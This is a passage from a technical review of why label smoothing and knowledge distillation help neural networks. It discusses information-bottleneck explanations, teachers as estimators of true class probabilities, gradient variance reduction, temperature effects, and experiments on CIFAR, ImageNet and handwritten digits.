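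Another problem, which Kolchinsky and colleagues point out, is that every point on the slope also has a trivial solution. For example, suppose a system outputs the correct class 78.3% of the time and a blank otherwise, at random. Its output holds 0.783 × 3.32 = 2.60 bits about the input, all of them about the class, so it lies at the same point on the curve as smoothing with α = 0.1. But the system gains nothing useful from discarding information at random, so being on the curve is not enough to make a representation useful.

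Their experiments on handwritten digits found other unhelpful solutions. They replaced I(X;T) in the objective with its square so that they could reach every point on the slope. Networks trained this way compressed by merging digits into arbitrary groups. One kept 1 and 7 separate and merged the other eight digits, and other runs with the same settings produced different groups.

Kudo replies that label smoothing rules out the trivial solutions because the designer chooses the target distribution and so specifies how to compress. That is correct, but the specified method is also a form of random forgetting. A draw from the smoothed output is the true class nine times in ten and otherwise a class chosen at random. Kudo adds that a solution's effect on generalisation can show whether it is trivial, and that smoothing works in practice. Here Kudo assumes the gain in accuracy that the theory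 needs to explain.

A better argument for the bottleneck account is based on the logits. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows, so different photographs of cars can end up with very different gaps. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest at one particular gap, so a network that fits them must give every training photograph of a car the same full list of probabilities. That list contains no information about the photograph beyond its class, and the last hidden layer may therefore keep less of that information too.

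Some observations fit this account. Müller and colleagues estimated that smoothing reduces the information that the logits contain about the input. Chhabra and colleagues plotted internal representations of clothing images and found that they formed more compact clusters with smoothing than with hard labels. Plain smoothing also placed all the clusters at equal distances from each other, which erased the relations between classes. Their own method, Label Smoothing++, made the clusters compact but kept those relations.

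If smoothing lowers I(X;T|Y) in the hidden layers and doesn't make the encoder depend more on its training set, the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues becomes tighter. That would be an information-theoretic reason for the gain, but showing it would require measuring both terms, with and without smoothing, in networks whose accuracy improves. Kudo's experiments measured neither term in a hidden layer.

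### Does compression predict accuracy in general?

The bottleneck account of smoothing relies on a broader claim that compression helps networks generalise, which researchers have disputed for a decade. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks first fit their labels and then compress their inputs, and they suggested that this compression explains why deep networks generalise.

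Saxe and colleagues soon found counterexamples. As *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts, their networks compressed with the tanh activation function but not with ReLU, which sets negative signals to zero. The ReLU networks still generalised well. Also, in many networks without randomness, I(X;T) is infinite or constant in theory, so the apparent compression came from the noise or rounding that researchers added to measure it. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes that compression can also occur in networks that generalise poorly.

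Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided much of the measurement problem in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* by training 375 networks in which the hidden units they studied output only 0 or 1. The information in such a layer is finite, and counting how often each output pattern occurs gives an estimate of it. With 10,000 test images, the estimates are reliable for layers of up to about ten units, so they measured only the smallest layers.

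Most of these networks did compress during training, but compression was a poor predictor of accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated 19 rank correlations between the information in a layer and the network's accuracy. Less information went with significantly higher accuracy in four cases and significantly lower accuracy in 12, although two of those 12 involved layers too wide for reliable estimates. On handwritten digits alone, the correlation ranged from −0.76 to +0.78, depending on the architecture. This is probably because a layer can lose information either by dropping irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task.

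Tight clusters are not reliable evidence of low information either, which weakens the argument from the cluster plots. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, compared clustering and information in about 500 networks. Among the many trained with Fischer's method, which explicitly penalises I(X;T|Y), the networks that kept more information usually had tighter clusters. They were also more accurate on test data, with a rank correlation of 0.74, though part of this correlation comes from networks that compressed so strongly that they failed to learn the task. In networks with random noise from dropout, the direction of the relation between clustering and information depended on the training settings.

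Adilova and colleagues explain the mismatch with a simple model in which each representation is a point plus random noise. Adding noise lowers the information about the input without tightening the clusters. If the noise is small enough, tight clusters can still hold a lot of information about individual inputs.

Kawaguchi and colleagues provide the best evidence that compression helps. They trained 540 networks on parts of CIFAR-10 and found that I(X;T|Y), averaged over layers, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the generalisation gap in the loss. When they added the encoder's dependence on its training set and took the layer with the smallest total, the rank correlation rose only to 0.86, but the linear correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.85. These networks had no built-in randomness, so the estimates again depended on added noise.

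These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Nothnagel and Geiger, because the two groups measured different outcomes. A network that learns very little does equally badly on training and test data, so it has a small generalisation gap but low accuracy. Label smoothing is of interest because it raises accuracy, which a smaller gap alone doesn't guarantee.

Compression of the network itself may matter more than compression of its representations. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, show that the encoder term is never larger than the average number of bits needed to describe the network's weights. They measure this kind of complexity indirectly, using a setup in which a sender transmits the training labels in blocks to a receiver who already has the images. Before each block, both train the same network on the labels sent so far, and a label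 takes fewer bits to send the more probable it is under that network. The measure is the total number of bits sent minus the number the labels would have taken under the final network, so it is low for a network that learns quickly from few examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with the generalisation error was above 0.9. Explaining label smoothing this way would require showing that smoothed labels lead to simpler networks, which doesn't follow from a theorem about the networks' outputs.

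## Does a teacher help by estimating the true class probabilities?

In the leading statistical explanation of distillation, the teacher gives the student information that hard labels leave out. Suppose four people in five would call the animal in an ambiguous image a cat, and the fifth would call it a dog. The true probabilities of the classes given the image, called the Bayes class probabilities, are then 80% cat and 20% dog. A dataset that records one person's answer contains a single random draw from this distribution, but a teacher that has learned the probabilities can give the student all of them.

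Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) made this idea precise in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. Below, p is the vector of true class probabilities for an image, t is the teacher's output, q is the student's output and h is the hard label. Losses are in natural-log units.

### What does a student gain from the true probabilities?

Take a model that is already fixed, and let ℓ be its loss, −ln q_Y, on a randomly drawn image X with a randomly drawn label Y. The law of total variance splits the variance of this loss:

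Var(ℓ) = E[Var(ℓ|X)] + Var(E[ℓ|X])

The term E[Var(ℓ|X)] comes from the randomness of the label for a given image, and Var(E[ℓ|X]) comes from differences between images. Training on p replaces ℓ with its average for the image, E[ℓ|X], which is the cross-entropy H(p,q). This removes the first term and leaves the expected loss unchanged. Averaging the loss over n independent examples divides both terms by n. Menon and colleagues prove the result from Jensen's inequality, and Zheng and Yang note that it follows directly from the law of total variance.

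Suppose an image has two possible classes, the true probability of class 1 is 0.8, and the model outputs 0.8 for class 1. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the label is class 1 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it is class 2. With hard labels, the loss averages 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50, and has a variance of 0.16 × (1.61 − 0.22)², or about 0.31. With the soft label (0.8, 0.2), the loss is always about 0.50, so its variance is zero.

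The gradient shows the same effect. This model already predicts the true probabilities, so training should leave it unchanged. With a hard label, the gradient with respect to the logit of class 1 is q − h, which is −0.2 four times in five and +0.8 the rest of the time. It averages zero but has a variance of 0.16. The soft label equals q, so its gradient is always zero.

This noise matters because training compares models by their average loss on a limited sample, and an unlucky set of labels can make a worse model look better. Menon and colleagues prove a generalisation bound whose main penalty grows with the square root of the loss variance divided by the number of training examples, so a less variable loss gives a tighter bound.

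Another experiment tested the idea on artificial data with known class probabilities. The two classes were bell-shaped clouds in ten dimensions that overlapped so much that even the best possible classifier is right only about 79% of the time. Over 100 trials at each sample size, a linear model trained on the true probabilities was clearly more accurate than one trained on hard labels when data were scarce. The gap narrowed as the sample grew, as the theory predicts, because averaging over many hard labels also removes their noise.

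The variance reduction is zero if the image determines its label, because the hard label is then the true distribution. It is also zero if the model has the same loss on every label that could occur.

### What if the teacher is wrong?

Real teachers only approximate p. Let L be the model's true expected loss and L_t its average loss on n examples labelled by the teacher. For losses with an upper limit, and a teacher that trained on separate data, Menon and colleagues show that

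E[(L_t − L)²] ≤ Var(H(t,q))/n + c E‖t − p‖²

where c is a constant and ‖t − p‖ is the ordinary distance between the two probability vectors. The variance term shrinks as the student sees more examples. The term for the teacher's error does not.

Hard labels have no such floor, so with enough data they should estimate the loss better than any imperfect teacher. In the two-class example, a teacher that always gives 0.7 instead of 0.8 shifts the estimated loss by 0.14. Hard labels give a better estimate than this teacher once there are more than 0.16/(0.8 − 0.7)², or 16, such images. If the teacher is off by only 0.02, it takes more than 400 images. This calculation assumes that the teacher errs in the same direction every time, and independent errors would do less harm.

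An imperfect teacher can still be useful alongside the hard labels. The review by Fang and colleagues describes a Bayesian interpretation of the usual loss, H(h,q) + λD(t‖q), in which the teacher supplies a prior belief about the student's output. The prior is proportional to the product of qₖ^(λtₖ) over the classes, which is the likelihood of having seen each class k λtₖ times. A weight of λ = 9 on the teacher's label (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) therefore counts as nine imaginary observations: 8.1 cars, 0.81 lorries and 0.09 carrots. The hard label adds one real observation. Under this interpretation, λ should reflect how much one trusts the teacher.

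The bound also implies that accuracy is the wrong test of a teacher, since accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Menon and colleagues distorted the true probabilities for their artificial data towards or away from 0.5 without changing which class was more likely. All the resulting teachers were equally accurate, but the undistorted one produced the best students, and student accuracy was closely related to the squared error of the teacher's probabilities.

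In an experiment on CIFAR-100, ResNet teachers with 8 to 56 layers were each distilled into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their test cross-entropy and calibration got worse. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. The true class probabilities are unknown, so cross-entropy on hard test labels is a proxy for the teacher's distance from them. A mismatch in size between teacher and student could also explain the result, although the general pattern held for students with 14 and 20 layers.

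This account explains the effect of temperature less well. Menon and colleagues regard temperature as a correction for overconfident teachers. In their test on CIFAR-100, a 32-layer teacher's probabilities had the lowest squared error at τ = 2, but the student did best at τ = 3. Their version also softens only the teacher's output, while ordinary distillation softens the student's output as well, which cancels the correction.

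The account applies only weakly to label smoothing. Menon and colleagues note that smoothing adds bias and reduces variance, because it multiplies the hard label by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the variance in the two-class example falls by 19%, from 0.31 to 0.25. However, smoothing shrinks the noise and the differences in hard-label loss between good and bad models by the same factor, so it does not make the good model easier to identify. Its remaining effect is a constant pull towards the uniform distribution, which is a form of regularisation.

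### How can a teacher learn the probabilities from hard labels?

Most experiments train the teacher and student on the same images. A large teacher can fit its training labels almost perfectly, and its outputs on those images are then close to the hard labels. Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, extend the theory to shared data. Their bound on the student's error again includes the teacher's distance from the true probabilities, but adds a term for the complexity of the teacher's model class. They construct cases in which each of these factors harms the student, so neither term is an artefact of the proof.

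For teachers that overfit, their remedy is cross-fitting:

1. Divide the data into several equal parts.
2. For each part, train a teacher on all the other parts.
3. Let that teacher label the part it has not seen.
4. Train one student on all the parts together.

For teachers that underfit, Dao and colleagues use the hard labels to correct the teacher's errors. Their students match log-probabilities, and the corrected target for class k is

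ln tₖ + γₖ(hₖ − tₖ)

The correction averages zero if the teacher's probabilities are right, and otherwise moves the target in the right direction on average. Setting γₖ = 1/tₖ removes most of the teacher's bias but can add a lot of noise. For the car photograph, the teacher gives "carrot" a probability of 0.01, so if the recorded label were "carrot", the target for that class would jump from −4.6 to about +94. Dao and colleagues therefore choose a smaller γ that balances bias against variance.

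On a credit-risk dataset with an overfitted teacher of 500 decision trees, cross-fitting improved the student's AUC by up to 4 percentage points. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On census data with teachers that were too shallow, loss correction sometimes made the student better than its teacher. On CIFAR-10, the two remedies raised accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points, but only after Dao and colleagues switched off image augmentation to make the teachers overfit.

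These remedies don't explain why ordinary distillation works without them. Dong, Liu and Shang (2022) offer an explanation in *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training for Knowledge Distillation*. They model an image as a set of patches, each showing a feature such as an eye or a wheel, and assume that the network treats a feature in much the same way wherever it appears. The network then can't memorise a separate answer for every image, so its prediction for a wheel has to average the labels of all training images with wheels. If 60% of those images are cars and 40% are lorries, it learns to predict 0.6 for car and 0.4 for lorry. Dong and colleagues prove that such a teacher approaches the true probabilities on its own training images as the data grow.

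This partly explains where a teacher's extra information comes from. The teacher's label for one image draws on the labels of many others, though the teacher adds no information to the dataset as a whole. The proof relies on the convenient assumption that the true probabilities for an image are a geometric mean of those for its features, and it shows only that a suitable solution exists, not that training finds it.

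### Does lower cross-entropy guarantee fewer errors?

The variance argument concerns the loss, but users care about errors. Zheng and Yang connect the two using an upper bound on the error rate that Yang and colleagues proved. On this view, a student that learns from a good estimate of p minimises an approximate upper bound on its error rate.

Later papers give different constants for this bound. Zheng and Yang state it with no extra factor, while Ye and colleagues multiply the cross-entropy by K, the number of classes. The original paper contains both versions, the first for random draws from q and the second for the most probable class. Ye and colleagues use the most probable class, so they are right to include K.

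A factor of 1 is too small for classifiers that pick the top class. A network that always gives probability 0.501 to the wrong class and 0.499 to the right one has an error rate of 1, but its cross-entropy is only 0.695.

But the factor K is far larger than necessary. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (Mandal, Lin and Srikant, 2024) uses a factor of 1/ln 2, about 1.44, for two classes, and the same reasoning works for any number of classes. If the top class is wrong, the right class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by ln 2. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural-log units into bits, so the error rate is at most the cross-entropy in bits.

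This version becomes informative once the cross-entropy falls below 0.69, however many classes there are. In the two-class example, the perfect model has a cross-entropy of 0.50, or 0.72 bits, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 72%, while the actual rate is 20%. No teacher can improve the bound further, because the cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the true probabilities. The bound is therefore too loose to explain the gain from distillation, which is typically a point or two of accuracy.

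### Does the noise really fall during training?

Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few random examples at each step. Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction*, show how a teacher steadies these estimates. At temperature 1, with weight α on the teacher, the gradient on the logits is the student's output minus the mixed label, which rearranges to

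(q − h) − α(t − h)

The part q − h is the student's ordinary gradient, and t − h is what the teacher's gradient would be on the same example. Both contain the same random label, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise. If teacher and student both output 0.8 in the two-class example and α is 0.5, the gradients on the logit halve to −0.1 and +0.4, and their variance falls from 0.16 to 0.04.

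The reduction is only partial because a teacher that is not at the optimum also adds bias. A teacher that fits every label exactly has t = h, so its part of the gradient is zero and distillation has no effect. The same subtraction holds for the weight gradients of linear models but is only approximate for deep networks, though Safaryan and colleagues found the approximation fairly close in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Their theory concerns how closely training approaches the minimum of its objective, so it doesn't by itself imply better accuracy on new images.

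*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) analyses training on fresh examples from the whole population, assuming the student is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. With hard labels and a fixed step size, training approaches the best solution but keeps fluctuating around it. With the true probabilities as labels, the gradient at the best solution is zero on every example, so the fluctuation stops. The theory also allows steps twice as large.

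For a teacher whose errors are random with variance ν, the noise at the optimum is

- with hard labels, the average of Σₖ ‖Jₖ‖²/pₖ;
- with the noisy teacher, the average of ν Σₖ ‖Jₖ‖²/pₖ².

Jₖ measures how strongly the output for class k responds to changes in the network's weights. Comparing the sums class by class shows that the teacher certainly helps if ν is smaller than every pₖ. For true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, errors of up to about 0.45 would be tolerable. This limit is generous mainly because the model assumes that errors average out to zero, whereas real teachers tend to make the same mistake on similar images.

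Cui and Pei (2026) studied noisy teachers that predict a number instead of a class in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* They prove that in linear regression, the variance between separately trained students is proportional to the variance of the teacher's noise. They then trained 1,000 students on house prices at each of several noise levels. The linear students behaved as predicted, but the variance between neural networks grew more than proportionally. Averaging k answers from the teacher divides the noise variance by k. Similarly, averaging infinitely many class labels sampled from a classifier gives its soft label. Averaging doesn't remove the teacher's systematic error, which is a separate term in Cui and Pei's formula for the student's error.

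### Do better probability estimates produce better students?

Morad and colleagues tested this with Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over their weights and average the outputs from several random draws. Their outputs are usually better calibrated than those of ordinary networks. On CIFAR-100, students of Bayesian teachers were more accurate than students of ordinary teachers for all 12 pairs of networks, by 0.8 to 4.3 points and 1.9 on average. Late in training, their accuracy also fluctuated 30% less in one pair.

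Some of these teachers were also more accurate, by as much as 3.3 points, which could also explain their students' gains. In a cleaner test, Morad and colleagues converted the ordinary teachers into Bayesian ones by placing a bell-shaped distribution around their trained weights. This made every teacher about half a point less accurate, yet 11 of the 12 students improved, by up to 3.2 points, and the average change was +0.9 points. For every kind of teacher, they report the best of six settings of temperature and weight, so tuning is unlikely to account for the difference.

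It is less certain that the student improved because the teacher was close to the true probabilities. A well-calibrated teacher isn't necessarily close to them. On CIFAR-100, a teacher that gave every class a probability of 1% for every image would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Averaging many versions of a network may also help the student in other ways, as averaging an ensemble does.

Other attempts to improve the estimates did worse in the same tests. Hamidi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train teachers with squared error instead of cross-entropy. This fits Menon and colleagues' bound, which measures a teacher by its squared error. When teacher and student were networks of the same family, the students of squared-error teachers were 0.9 to 3.5 points less accurate than those of ordinary teachers. However, squared-error teachers gave better students at a temperature of 1 with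 no hard-label term. The theory would recommend this setting if a teacher's output is a good estimate of p, since any softening would distort the estimate. Teachers trained for high conditional mutual information brought little gain.

### What happens when the labels are almost certain?

Under this account, a teacher should help most where labels are most random. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures the randomness left in a hard label once the image is known, and replacing the label with the true probabilities removes all of it. The table shows how this randomness shrinks for a two-class image and a perfect model.

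| True probability of the likelier class | Entropy of the label given the image | Variance of the loss | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.21 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 bits | 0.05 | 0.0010 |

Handwritten digits are close to the bottom of this table. Hinton and colleagues' large network made only 67 errors on its test set, so the image determines the label more than 99% of the time. The labels had hardly any noise to remove, yet distillation halved the small network's errors.

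Mandal and colleagues found an even larger effect with a simpler task, deciding whether a digit is greater than 4. The teacher had 512 hidden units, and the students had between 4 and 8. They also ran an easier version without the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which people and networks tend to confuse.

| Digits | Hidden units in student | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 95.77% | 96.58% |
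| All | 6 | 95.33% | 96.00% |
| All | 4 | 88.84% | 95.62% |
| Without 1, 4, 7 and 9 | 8 | 97.19% | 97.67% |
| Without 1, 4, 7 and 9 | 4 | 93.04% | 95.83% |

The smallest student gained 6.8 points on a task whose labels are almost free of noise. The task has only two classes, so the teacher could not have helped by ranking the wrong classes either. Mandal and colleagues don't say how many runs they averaged for each figure, and a network with four hidden units may have got stuck during training in one of those runs.

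Their theory suggests a different cause. It compares how many hidden units suffice to reach a training error of ε when the classes are separated by a margin γ. Ignoring logarithms, about 1/(γ²ε) units suffice with soft labels and about 1/γ⁴ with hard labels, so the figure for soft labels is lower if the margin is small enough. Both figures are upper limits, so this doesn't prove that hard labels need more units. Every training example in the theorem has one definite class, so the true probabilities are 0 and 1, but by the theorem's definitions the soft label never gives the correct class more than about 0.62. These labels are therefore very poor estimates of the true probabilities. They help because a network can fit them with small logits, which it can produce without moving its weights far from where they started.

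Menon and colleagues would count such softness as an error, because they argue that a teacher's probabilities should reflect real ambiguity in the image and not the teacher's own lack of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues' hand-made teacher is another difficulty for the idea that teachers help by estimating the true class probabilities. It worked about as well as real teachers on CIFAR-100, but it gave every image of a class the same label and so estimated nothing about individual images.

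The right answer may be uncertain given the features a small student can detect, but a teacher that gives the true probabilities for the full image doesn't capture that uncertainty. For example, many 4s and 9s may be indistinguishable to a network with four hidden units, even if the pixels make the digit obvious. The useful probabilities would then be those given the student's features. The teacher would instead label a clear 4 as certainly a 4, exactly as the hard label does.

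## Why can a more accurate teacher produce a worse student?

A method that makes a teacher more accurate can also make its labels less useful to a student. Müller and colleagues found this in 2019 when they repeated Hinton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. The table gives errors on 10,000 test images.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's errors | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, with dropout | 67 | 74 |
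| Smoothed labels, without dropout | 59 | 91 |

Both students made far fewer errors than the small network that Hinton and colleagues trained without a teacher, which made 146. The two students aren't entirely comparable, because their teachers also differed in dropout.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10, with a 56-layer ResNet as the teacher and AlexNet, an older and weaker network, as the student. Smoothing improved the teacher for values of α up to 0.6. The baseline was a student trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of hard-label teachers beat it at every temperature from 1 to 16, but students of smoothed teachers did no better than that baseline, and sometimes worse.

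### How can smoothing erase information?

Müller and colleagues' explanation starts in the last hidden layer. Let v be that layer's output for an image and wₖ the weights that lead from it to class k, so that the logit is the product v·wₖ. The weights act as a template for the class, because

‖v − wₖ‖² = ‖v‖² − 2v·wₖ + ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually differs little between classes. A higher logit for a class therefore means that v lies closer to that class's template.

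Training with hard labels pushes a network to place a car photograph close to the car template and far from the others, but not at any particular distance. A car that looks faintly like a lorry can end up nearer to the lorry template than other cars do. Smoothed labels give all wrong classes the same probability, so the network fits them best when every car is equally far from the lorry and carrot templates. When Müller and colleagues plotted training images from three classes, hard labels gave broad clusters, while smoothed labels gave tight ones at the corners of a regular triangle. A student trained on the smoothed teacher's outputs can no longer learn from them which cars resemble lorries.

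They also tried to measure the loss, using 300 aeroplanes and 300 dogs from the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. Run several randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image through the network, and record d, the difference between the aeroplane and dog logits.
2. Treat the values of d for image i as a bell curve, with its own mean but the same variance for all images.
3. Estimate how well a value of d identifies its image:

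I ≈ average of log₂ [ p(d|i) / ((1/600) Σⱼ p(d|j)) ]

The result can range from 0 to log₂ 600, or 9.2 bits. It rose quickly early in training and then slowly fell, especially in the network trained with smoothing. Late in training, it was only slightly above 1 bit. One bit is enough to distinguish aeroplanes from dogs, so by then d contained almost no other information about the image.

### Do smoothed teachers always do harm?

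Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, accept that smoothing erases information but argue that this is mostly harmless. A student can easily tell a poodle from a tench (a fish) without knowing how much each poodle resembles a tench. Pairs such as toy and miniature poodles are harder to distinguish, and the tighter clusters that smoothing produces move those two classes further apart.

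The students were trained only on the teacher's outputs, at a temperature of 1, and the results are averages of three runs. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Teacher trained on hard labels | Teacher trained on smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 teacher | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 student | 71.4 | 71.8 |
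| ImageNet | ResNet-50 student | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| CUB | ResNet-50 teacher | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 student | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| CUB | ResNet-50 student | 80.9 | 82.4 |

On CUB, the smoothed teacher was 1.6 points more accurate, which could explain its students' gains. The ImageNet teachers were almost equally accurate, so the gains there are better evidence that smoothing can improve a teacher's labels. A smoothed teacher also produced a better student in German-to-English translation.

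To measure the erased information, Shen and colleagues calculated how much the teacher's outputs vary within a class:

(1/K) Σ_c (average of ‖pᵢ − p̄_c‖² over the images in class c)

Here pᵢ is the output for image i and p̄_c is the mean output for its class. Smoothing lowered this variance from 0.322 to 0.311 for ResNet-50 and left it almost unchanged for ResNet-18. Longer training with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered it to 0.300 even without smoothing.

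But this is a poor measure of dark knowledge. If half of all cars get the output (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the other half get (0.90, 0.01, 0.09), the variance is only 0.003. Values a hundred times larger must come mostly from images the network gets wrong or is unsure about. That would also explain why Shen and colleagues found that the measure closely tracks accuracy.

### Does temperature explain the disagreement?

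In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) argue that both sides were right, but at different temperatures. They repeated Shen and colleagues' experiments at four temperatures, again using ResNet-50 teachers and averaging the results of three runs.

| Dataset and student | Teacher's labels | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 3 | τ = 64 |
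|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Hard | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Smoothed | 71.6 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Hard | 76.5 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Smoothed | 77.0 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | Hard | 80.2 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 73.6 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | Smoothed | 80.9 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 67.2 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | Hard | 82.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
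| CUB, ResNet-50 | Smoothed | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 |

(For the ImageNet ResNet-18 student of the smoothed teacher, another table in the same paper gives 68.8, 67.7 and 64.5 at the three higher temperatures. The pattern is the same.)

At τ = 1, the smoothed teacher is always at least as good as the unsmoothed one. At higher temperatures it is much worse for the small student, but makes much less difference to the larger one. If the temperature is tuned for each teacher, smoothing makes almost no difference with ResNet-18 and gains 0.5 to 0.8 points with ResNet-50.

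Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the damage to "systematic diffusion". A smoothed teacher retains some information about which classes are similar. For standard poodles, theirs still gave "miniature poodle" at least 100 times the probability of each of 976 other classes. Raising the temperature brings the miniature poodle's probability closer to that of the correct class. This pulls the student's clusters for the two breeds back together and undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues had found useful.

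To test this, they measured distances between class centres in the student's last hidden layer for five breeds of retriever and five kinds of snake. They expressed these as shares of the total distance to a set of similar and dissimilar classes. When τ rose from 1 to 3, the distance to similar classes shrank on unseen images by an average of 3.0% for ResNet-18 and 0.8% for ResNet-50, and ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.0 and 1.2 points respectively. On training images, however, the distances shrank about equally, by 1.5% and 1.7%, so the diffusion may be a symptom of the small student's poor generalisation rather than its cause.

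The proposed mechanism also has a gap, because the 976 unlikely classes don't stay negligible at higher temperatures, contrary to what Chandrasegaran and colleagues say. At τ = 3, a ratio of 100 between two probabilities shrinks to its cube root, 4.6. If a teacher reproduced the smoothed ImageNet labels exactly, the correct class would have a probability of 90% at τ = 1 but only 2% at τ = 3. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would be unaffected, because its logits are also divided by τ. But a small student can't match its teacher perfectly, and at high temperatures it has to use much of its capacity to fit hundreds of unlikely classes.

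Excessive softness seems to account for much of the damage. On CUB, at τ = 3, ResNet-18 did 2.6 points worse with the smoothed teacher than with the hard-label one. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues raised the hard-label teacher's temperature to 5.6, so that both teachers' labels had the same average entropy, the difference fell to 0.5 points. For MobileNet-v2 it fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. They rightly conclude from the remaining differences that softness can't fully explain the results, but it explains most of this gap.

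Temperature doesn't fully resolve the original dispute either. It could explain Müller and colleagues' digit experiment, where the student matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature. But they used their smoothed CIFAR-10 teachers at τ = 1, where Chandrasegaran and colleagues would expect them to work well. The weaker student and the small number of classes may have made a difference, but neither group tested that.

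### What if the training labels are wrong?

Some of what a teacher remembers about individual images is harmful. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images a random label. They then trained teachers on the corrupted data and distilled each into a student of the same architecture at τ = 2. Smoothing the teacher raised the student's accuracy from 64.0% to 64.5% for ResNet-32 and from 64.3% to 65.6% for ResNet-56. (They report much larger gains on CIFAR-10, but their figures there for ordinary distillation match those for networks trained without a teacher, so the gains are doubtful.)

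The teacher's predictions on the mislabelled training images suggest that smoothing made it memorise fewer wrong labels, and so pass fewer on to the student. Without smoothing, a ResNet-32 teacher predicted the true class for 39.9% of these images and repeated the wrong label for 17.9%. With α = 0.2, it predicted the true class for 53.0% and repeated the wrong label for 8.3%.

Another remedy, "forward correction", worked even better. It builds the assumed label noise into the loss, so that the network's own output estimates the uncorrupted labels. Students of teachers trained this way reached 66.7% and 66.4% accuracy. Forward correction makes a network more confident, so the students' gains probably came from more accurate labels rather than softer ones.

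### Why can half-trained teachers do better?

*Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared fully trained teachers with copies saved halfway through training. The temperature and the weight of the hard labels were tuned for each pair of networks. WRN stands for Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more units in each layer.

| Dataset | Teacher | Accuracy: finished | Accuracy: halfway | Student | Taught by finished | Taught by halfway |
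|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-2 | 76.5 | 63.0 | WRN-40-1 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-2 | 76.5 | 63.0 | MobileNet-v2 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 73.4 | 59.4 | ResNet-32 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 73.4 | 59.4 | MobileNet-v2 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 73.9 | 66.1 | ResNet-18 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 69.1 | MobileNet-v2 | 66.6 | 66.8 |

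Three of the four gains on CIFAR-100 are within the spread between runs, but students did no worse with teachers that were 8 to 14 points less accurate. Every CIFAR-100 student except the MobileNet-v2 taught by WRN-40-2 did better with some other checkpoint. However, Wang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint after seeing the students' scores, which biases the comparison in favour of the checkpoints.

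Ensembles showed the same pattern. An ensemble of two finished teachers from separate training runs was on average 3.1 points more accurate than a "snapshot ensemble" of one finished teacher and its own halfway copy. Yet students of the snapshot ensembles were about half a point more accurate. Pairing a halfway copy with a finished teacher from a different run worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from the halfway copy.

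Wang and colleagues explain this with the information bottleneck, relying on the disputed claim that networks compress their inputs late in training. If a picture of a man driving a car is labelled "car", a fully trained teacher may have discarded the information about the man, while the outputs of a teacher stopped halfway through training still contain some of it. The half-trained teacher's mistakes do the student little harm because the student also trains on the hard labels.

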